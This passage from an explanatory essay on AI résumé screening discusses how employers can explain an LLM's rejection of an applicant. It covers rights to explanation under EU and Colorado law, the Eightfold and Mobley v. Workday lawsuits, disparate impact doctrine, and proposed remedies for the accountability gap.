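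The checklist explains the rejection only if the employer uses it to make the decision. If the model generates both the checklist and a score of 66, the score need not depend on the checklist, since the model could correct "absent" to "present" and still return 66.

The employer adds "wrote automated tests with pytest" to the résumé, changing nothing else, and reruns the system. One rerun isn't enough, because even an unchanged résumé can get a different score. The employer should also test an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and Rastogi's experiment shows why. These are invented results from 20 runs of each version.

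| Version of the résumé | Runs with 70 points or more |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 of 20 |
| With the sentence about automated testing | 14 of 20 |
| With an irrelevant sentence | 4 of 20 |

If the added sentence made no difference, a gap as large as 3 versus 14 would occur only about once in a thousand such tests. The employer can tell the applicant that clearer evidence of automated testing would probably have changed the result. It should also reconsider its decision on that requirement, because she already had the experience and only the wording changed.

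The answer holds only for this résumé, model and set of instructions. When Roy and colleagues removed workflow coordination from a hospital manager's résumé, the score fell by about 8 points with Nemotron-3-Ultra and 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. Removing quality and safety experience lowered it by less than 1 point with Nemotron-3-Ultra and 9 points with GPT-OSS-120B. With MiniMax-M3, adding a preferred qualification, experience of hospital information systems, lowered the score by about 2 points. An applicant who followed advice based on one of these models could therefore gain nothing at an employer that uses a different one.

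Some changes also work only in combination. Clearer evidence of testing might raise the engineer's score by three points, and two more months of experience might raise it by another three. Neither change alone would take her from 66 to 70, but both together might. Testing every combination of ten facts would take 1,024 versions of the résumé, even if each version were scored only once.

Rankings are even harder to explain this way, because the result depends on who else applied. Suppose the employer takes the top 100, and the better-worded résumé scores 74. The engineer would have gone forward if the applicant in 100th place had 73 points, but the same résumé would fail next month if the 100th applicant had 77. The employer can tell her what would have been enough this time, but it can't promise it will be enough again. If the model compares résumés directly, the employer also has to rerun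 the comparison with the other applicants' résumés, presenting them in several orders.

**An employer can apply a plain rule after the model has extracted the facts.** The model lists the applicant's skills and dates, and ordinary software puts forward everyone with at least three years' experience and all three required skills. The employer can then state exactly why the system rejected someone. In this case, it rejected the applicant because it had recorded only 34 months of experience and no skill in automated testing.

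The employer has to give both reasons. If it mentions only automated testing, the applicant can correct that mistake and still fail because of the missing two months. When each unmet requirement is enough for rejection, the applicant needs to know all of them to understand what would have changed the result.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied this problem in seven rule systems, including those for American public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one example, a model correctly told a family applying for public housing that their assets exceeded the limit, but reducing their assets would not have made them eligible because they also owned a suitable home. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more separate reasons, correcting only one was almost never enough to reverse it.

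The study also shows why the employer shouldn't ask an LLM to write the explanation freely, even when the rule is simple. The five strongest commercial models usually named enough facts to reverse a refusal, but their average success rate fell to 84% when there were four or more separate reasons. When 13 models addressed the person directly, following their advice exactly as written would have reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Asking for every reason helped the weaker models considerably. Ordinary software can list every unmet requirement without these errors, and a person can write the rest of the letter.

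A plain rule doesn't explain the extraction, so the employer can see that the model missed the pytest line, but not why. The rule also gives up some of the flexibility that employers use LLMs for. It can count months and check for SQL, but a model or a person still has to judge "strong communication skills". And it will reject an outstanding engineer who is two months short of the requirement unless someone has the authority to make an exception.

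The plain rule seems the best of these options for requirements that an employer can state precisely. It would use the checklist as its input, and a person would check disputed items. Reruns are more useful for finding faults in a scoring system than for advising applicants.

### What an applicant can demand in Europe

The strongest right to an explanation comes from a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian company had refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient. The court ruled that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different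 personal data would have changed the result.

Rerunning the model with one fact changed would fit that suggestion. Giving an explanation written by the model is riskier, because the court asked for the principles actually applied and the employer usually can't show that the explanation reflects them. No court has yet issued an equivalent ruling on how employers should explain an LLM's score.

The right to an explanation comes from the GDPR's rules on access to personal data, and the applicant has to ask for it. The employer normally has one month to reply. An employer clearly has to explain the logic of a solely automated decision, but one that gives every applicant meaningful human review may only have to provide a copy of the personal data it holds about them. That copy could still include the score and the model's written assessment.

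Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation when an employer relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has significant adverse effects on them, even if a person was involved in the decision. The employer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But applicants probably can't use this right until the postponed rules for hiring systems start to apply in December 2027, and it may not cover older systems even then. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

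"The main elements of the decision" could mean the unmet requirements, the score and cutoff, or only a general description of the process, and courts will have to decide which. An employer that uses a plain rule could provide any of these, but one that relies on a single overall score would have difficulty identifying the unmet requirements.

### What an applicant can demand in the United States

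Colorado's earlier AI act would have required employers to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The company xAI challenged it in court, and a judge suspended its enforcement in April 2026, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The state then replaced it with the act that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's new act requires an employer to send the applicant a notice within 30 days of an adverse decision if a covered system materially influenced it. The notice must plainly describe the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain the applicant's rights, including the right to human review, and how to ask for more information. On request, the applicant can learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the vendor has given the employer these details.

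The engineer might therefore receive a letter saying that the employer has not selected her for an interview, that software scored her application against the job requirements, and that the score helped determine who went forward. The act itself doesn't require the letter to mention 66 points, the cutoff of 70 or automated testing. But it does require the attorney general to adopt rules on these notices, and those rules may clarify what the notices must contain and how employers should describe the system's role.

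She can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data, but the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from this right. If the software had dropped a job from her résumé, she could have it restored, but she can't demand that the employer change her score from 66 to 72. It is less clear whether she can have "Automated testing: absent" corrected, because she can argue that it is a false statement about her work history and the employer can argue that it is an evaluation.

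**The case against Eightfold.** Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to get more information through the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs companies that supply reports on people to lenders, employers and others. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold, whose software assesses applicants for large employers. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains their argument that Eightfold's "match score" is a consumer report under the Act. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says that the software also labelled applicants with terms such as "introvert" before anyone had read their applications. The plaintiffs complain that they had no way to review or dispute the data, according to FindLaw, a legal information site.

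Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company says it only supplies software for employers to analyse information that applicants provide. According to Bloomberg Government, the plaintiffs allege that it also collected personal data on more than a billion workers from other sources. This difference may matter, because a company that gathers information about people and sells assessments of them looks much more like a credit agency than one that only processes an employer's own files. There appears to be no published ruling on the motion yet, so applicants can't rely on this theory.

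If the plaintiffs win, an employer that uses such a score would have to give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of her rights before rejecting her. She could then dispute inaccurate information. This would come earlier than Colorado's notice and might let her point out the pytest line while the job was still open. But the law covers the accuracy of reports and wouldn't require anyone to explain how a model produced the score of 66. A reporting agency also doesn't have to include risk scores or similar predictions when someone asks for her own file.

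### How trade secrets limit the answer

| Source of the right | What the applicant would receive | Effect of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| EU court ruling of 2025 | An explanation of how the system used her data, on request | A court or data protection authority weighs the secret against her rights |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Other EU or national law may restrict the explanation |
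| Colorado's act | A notice of the decision and the system's role, with more detail on request | The employer may withhold a secret but has to tell her so |

In the Austrian case, the court rejected a national rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something secret has to show it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. In Colorado, the applicant learns that the employer has withheld something, but the act's provisions on notices give her no similar procedure for testing the employer's claim to secrecy. A vendor can also withhold information from the employer if it tells the employer it is doing so, and the employer then has less to pass on.

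The engineer could find the mistake if she had her score, the cutoff, the checklist and the passages from her résumé. An employer could send her all of these without revealing the vendor's instructions or software, which the vendor understandably wants to protect from competitors. Disclosing the model itself would help her much less, since even its developer couldn't tell from it why she scored 66.

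## Who is answerable for a rejection nobody can explain?

Suppose a backend engineer scores 66, below the cutoff of 70, and never learns why. The employer is still answerable for rejecting her because it chose the system, but she may be unable to prove that it broke any law. Calling someone "responsible" for such a rejection can mean four different things.

| Meaning | Test | The engineer's rejection |
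|---|---|---|
| Being the cause | Would the result have been different without it? | The model overlooked her pytest work, a manager set the cutoff at 70, and her résumé never used the words "automated testing" |
| Being to blame | Could this person have known better and acted differently? | Perhaps the manager who approved the system without testing it, perhaps nobody |
| Owing an explanation | Does this person or company have to answer to applicants? | The employer, even if its explanation is incomplete |
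| Owing compensation | Does the law make this person or company pay? | Often nobody, unless the rejection was discriminatory or broke another law |

A company can owe someone compensation without being to blame for the harm. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer normally has to pay, even if nobody in its office did anything wrong. So even if nobody can be found to blame for the engineer's rejection, someone may still owe her an explanation or compensation.

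### The argument that nobody is answerable

An accountability gap exists when a decision harms someone and nobody can explain the decision or has to answer for it. The argument that LLM screening creates such a gap has five premises.

1. The recruiter did not decide to reject the engineer, because the recruiter never opened her file.
2. The employer did not understand why the system gave her 66 points.
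3. The vendor did not choose to reject her, because it built a general product and knew nothing about her.
4. The model cannot answer for the rejection, because nobody can sue it or make it pay, and its stated reasons may be false.
5. Only someone who chose or understood a particular rejection can be answerable for it.

If all five are true, nobody is answerable.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a general version of this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns follows rules nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that our usual ideas of responsibility don't cover some of the harm they cause.

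His argument only partly supports the premise about the employer. An employer can't predict which qualified applicants its system will reject, but it can estimate how many by testing the system, so an employer that never runs a test has chosen not to know. If the employer estimates from a test that the system will reject 10 of the 200 qualified applicants, and uses it anyway, it knowingly accepts about 10 wrongful rejections.

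The premise about the recruiter is true if she read only the top 100 files. But someone decided that she would read only those and that everyone else would get a rejection email. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. She warns that the person nearest the system may take the blame, even if they had little control over it, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. A recruiter who clicked "approve" on 1,900 rejections could easily end up in this position.

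The vendor may have chosen the model, written the default instructions and decided how the software extracts text. Any of these choices could explain why the system missed the engineer's pytest work, even though the vendor did not single her out. The developer of a general chatbot that a recruiter uses without telling anyone can more plausibly say it had no part in the rejection.

The model indeed can't answer for anything, but neither can a keyword filter, and nobody thinks that an employer escapes responsibility by using one.

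The fifth premise is the weakest. An employer that can't explain its system's rejections still chose the system, the criteria, the cutoff and the amount of human review, and it saved the cost of reading the applications. It can reasonably be expected to answer for the results of choosing a system it can't explain.

This reply identifies who must answer but gives the engineer no reasons or proof. To win a discrimination case, she would have to show an unlawful motive or an unlawful effect, and the employer can honestly say that it doesn't know why she scored 66. An applicant can learn less from an employer that understands its system poorly. In the main American lawsuit on hiring software, the court has let applicants sue a vendor, but they have struggled to get the evidence they need.

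### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, but he sued only Workday. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing for that employer.

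Workday replied that federal discrimination law doesn't cover software vendors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). The laws on race, age and disability discrimination count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. At this stage of the case, she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

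Lin had asked Workday about an imaginary vendor that secretly builds a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers that use it don't know, so they don't intend to discriminate. Unless the vendor is liable as their agent, nobody seems to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

Lin also explained which vendors are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software has no part in the decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. Lin based her reasoning on the function employers had delegated, regardless of the technology, so it should also apply to an LLM that scores résumés. It is less clear how her reasoning would apply to the developer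 of a general chatbot.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. This limits how much of the gap her ruling can close. The imaginary vendor is liable because it knew what its tool did. If neither the vendor nor the employer knows why a system rejects people, an applicant has to rely on disparate impact, a form of liability for unjustified unequal effects that doesn't require intent.

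In May 2025 the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join his age claim. Mobley needed little evidence at this stage, and Workday could later ask the court to reverse the order. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody could have been refused a recommendation. Lin answered that a "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that compares applicants' skills with the job posting, might count as a refusal. Applicants didn't have to show that they were qualified, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect a claim for damages.

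In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reports. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the opposite, so a higher court could still end this part of the case.

A magistrate judge's ruling of 29 May 2026 illustrates the accountability gap. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge denied the plaintiffs both Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data. The tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not oblige it to disclose the results. The applicant data belonged to the employers, and Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Yet when the plaintiffs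 demanded data from third parties, some told them to ask Workday instead.

On 22 June 2026 Lin let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman and colleagues write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin held a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, so the plaintiffs don't first have to prove a case against each employer. Lin struck out a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory based on Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

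Workday then asked for permission to appeal the age ruling early. Lin refused in July, reasoning that an appeal at that point would not bring the case materially closer to its end (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

The plaintiffs asked in September to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions", and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't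 include it.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, since most job applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications and 27 million offers through Workday in 2024, about one offer for every 13 applications. A better test would be whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones at the 112 employers than at the others. The missing age data is a more serious weakness in the plaintiffs' case.

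The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and there appears to be no more recent ruling. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. It says that its AI evaluates qualifications and is not trained to use or identify protected characteristics, and that its customers make the decisions.

### Liability without intent

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that an employment practice that disproportionately excludes minority candidates can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

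A claim has up to three stages. The applicant must first show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally good practice that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a hiring model advances 6% of applicants from group A and 3.5% from group B, and statistical tests rule out chance. In a disparate impact case, a claimant from group B doesn't have to explain why the model gave anyone a particular score. The employer has to justify the system, for example with a study showing that the scores predict job performance. An employer with neither an explanation nor such a study will struggle to do this, so it bears much of the risk of using a system it doesn't understand.

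A claimant may find it hard to identify a specific practice when the model combines everything into one score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a claimant treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as a specific practice, at least enough to let the claim proceed.

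Disparate impact law does not help everyone who is wrongly rejected. If the model misses skills like the engineer's pytest experience equally often in every group, she has no discrimination claim. American law generally lets private employers reject applicants for a bad reason, or for no reason, unless the reason is specifically prohibited. She may therefore have no right to compensation for an ordinary mistake, even if she can prove exactly what went wrong.

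### The federal government's retreat

President Trump signed an order on 23 April 2025 directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, went further on 9 June 2026. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and press employers to take race into account. Under this interpretation, Title VII prohibits "only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

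If courts adopted this reading, using an LLM with a bias that nobody intended or knew about would seldom violate Title VII. The opinion also says that an employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department's summary adds that claimants must prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. When nobody can explain the system, these requirements would shift most of the burden of not knowing back to the applicant.

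Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Both say the opinion is not a court ruling.

The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its guidance. On 30 June it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports. In December it approved a final rule rescinding its employee selection guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. Employers can still calculate the ratio, but the agency no longer endorses it as a standard.

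On 8 December the EEOC also voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the demographics of their workforces, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). This could make claims harder to prove. In Mobley's case, the magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs most of what they wanted but ordered Workday to hand over its own workforce demographic reports, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its staff.

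Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion changes neither Title VII nor the right to bring a private disparate impact claim. The opinion also concerns only Title VII, and Mobley's age and disability claims rest on other federal laws. But applicants now have to find a lawyer and pay for statistical analysis that a federal agency might once have provided.

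States can also enforce their own laws. Lin's June ruling suggests that California's law can reach vendors based there even when the applicants live elsewhere. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Applicants there still have to prove discrimination.

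The federal retreat may also lead employers to test less. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias. An employer that stops would take a considerable risk, because private claimants and states can still sue over effects it no longer measures.

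### Ways to close the gap

The least controversial remedy is to require employers to keep a decision record for every applicant. The engineer's lawyer could then trace what happened to her application. The strongest objection is that even a complete record wouldn't show why she was rejected. Applicants may also never see the record, as the plaintiffs in Mobley's case discovered. A duty to keep records needs a right of access and a penalty for missing records. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that if an employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, a claimant or agency may be able to infer adverse impact from the missing data.

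A law could instead shift the burden of proof to the employer. An applicant who showed that she met the stated requirements would win unless the employer proved that it had a legitimate reason to reject her. EU law already does this in discrimination cases once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a software job without interviewing her or giving reasons. The court ruled that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that the company's refusal to disclose any information could help to establish a presumption of discrimination.

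The objection to shifting the burden of proof to employers is that honest ones would have to defend decisions they can't reconstruct. If 1% of the 1,900 rejected applicants brought claims, and each claim took ten hours to answer, the employer would spend 190 hours on them, compared with 158 hours to read every rejected file. Employers might also pay to settle weak claims. It seems better to shift the burden only when the employer has no usable record of the decision, because a careful employer can avoid the shift by keeping one.

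If the vendor and the employer are each liable for the whole loss, the applicant can recover it from either, and the two companies can divide the cost afterwards. The GDPR already has a similar rule for companies responsible for the same unlawful use of personal data. Shared liability would help the engineer, who can't tell whether the vendor's text extraction or the employer's criteria caused her rejection.

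The vendor can object that it would pay for choices it didn't make. An employer might set an unreasonably high cutoff, or require experience that the job doesn't need and that few women have. Workday similarly says that each customer switches on and configures the features it uses. The objection is a good reason to let a vendor recover the money from an employer that misused its product, but a weak reason to exempt vendors altogether, since employers can't inspect or repair the model.

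Contracts can settle some of this in advance. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to their own applicant and scoring data, the results of any bias tests, and the vendor's help with lawsuits and regulatory inquiries. But the applicant isn't a party to the contract, and a small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Contracts can also make evidence harder to get. In Mobley's case, Workday didn't have to produce its customers' data because a contract clause gave them ownership of it.

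An employer could also name one person who answers for the screening system. This gives applicants someone to contact and gives a manager a reason to ask for tests. The strongest objection, drawn from Elish's work, is that the company may choose a junior recruiter to take the blame. The named person should therefore have the authority and budget to test the system and stop it. The company should still pay any compensation. Lin's 2024 order cites an appeals court ruling that individual supervisors aren't liable under federal job discrimination laws, partly because an employer that has to pay has a strong incentive to correct its staff.

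The most drastic remedy is to ban rejections that the employer can't explain. Employers could still use a model to find evidence in résumés, but they would have to apply plain rules or have a person decide. One objection is that human judgment is often just as hard to explain. A recruiter who writes "not a strong fit" may not know why they thought so. Human judgment can also be less accurate. In the study of teacher recruitment, GPT-4 screened better than people did. A ban could therefore replace an accurate system with a less accurate one whose only advantage is that it gives reasons.

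A narrower ban would let employers use scores to decide which applications to read first, but would let them reject an applicant only if they can show that the applicant failed to meet a requirement. This would be a problem when too many applicants qualify. If 200 of the 2,000 applicants meet every requirement and only 100 can go forward, the employer has to turn down 100 qualified people. It could choose among the 200 by lottery and explain the result, but most employers would rather rank them.
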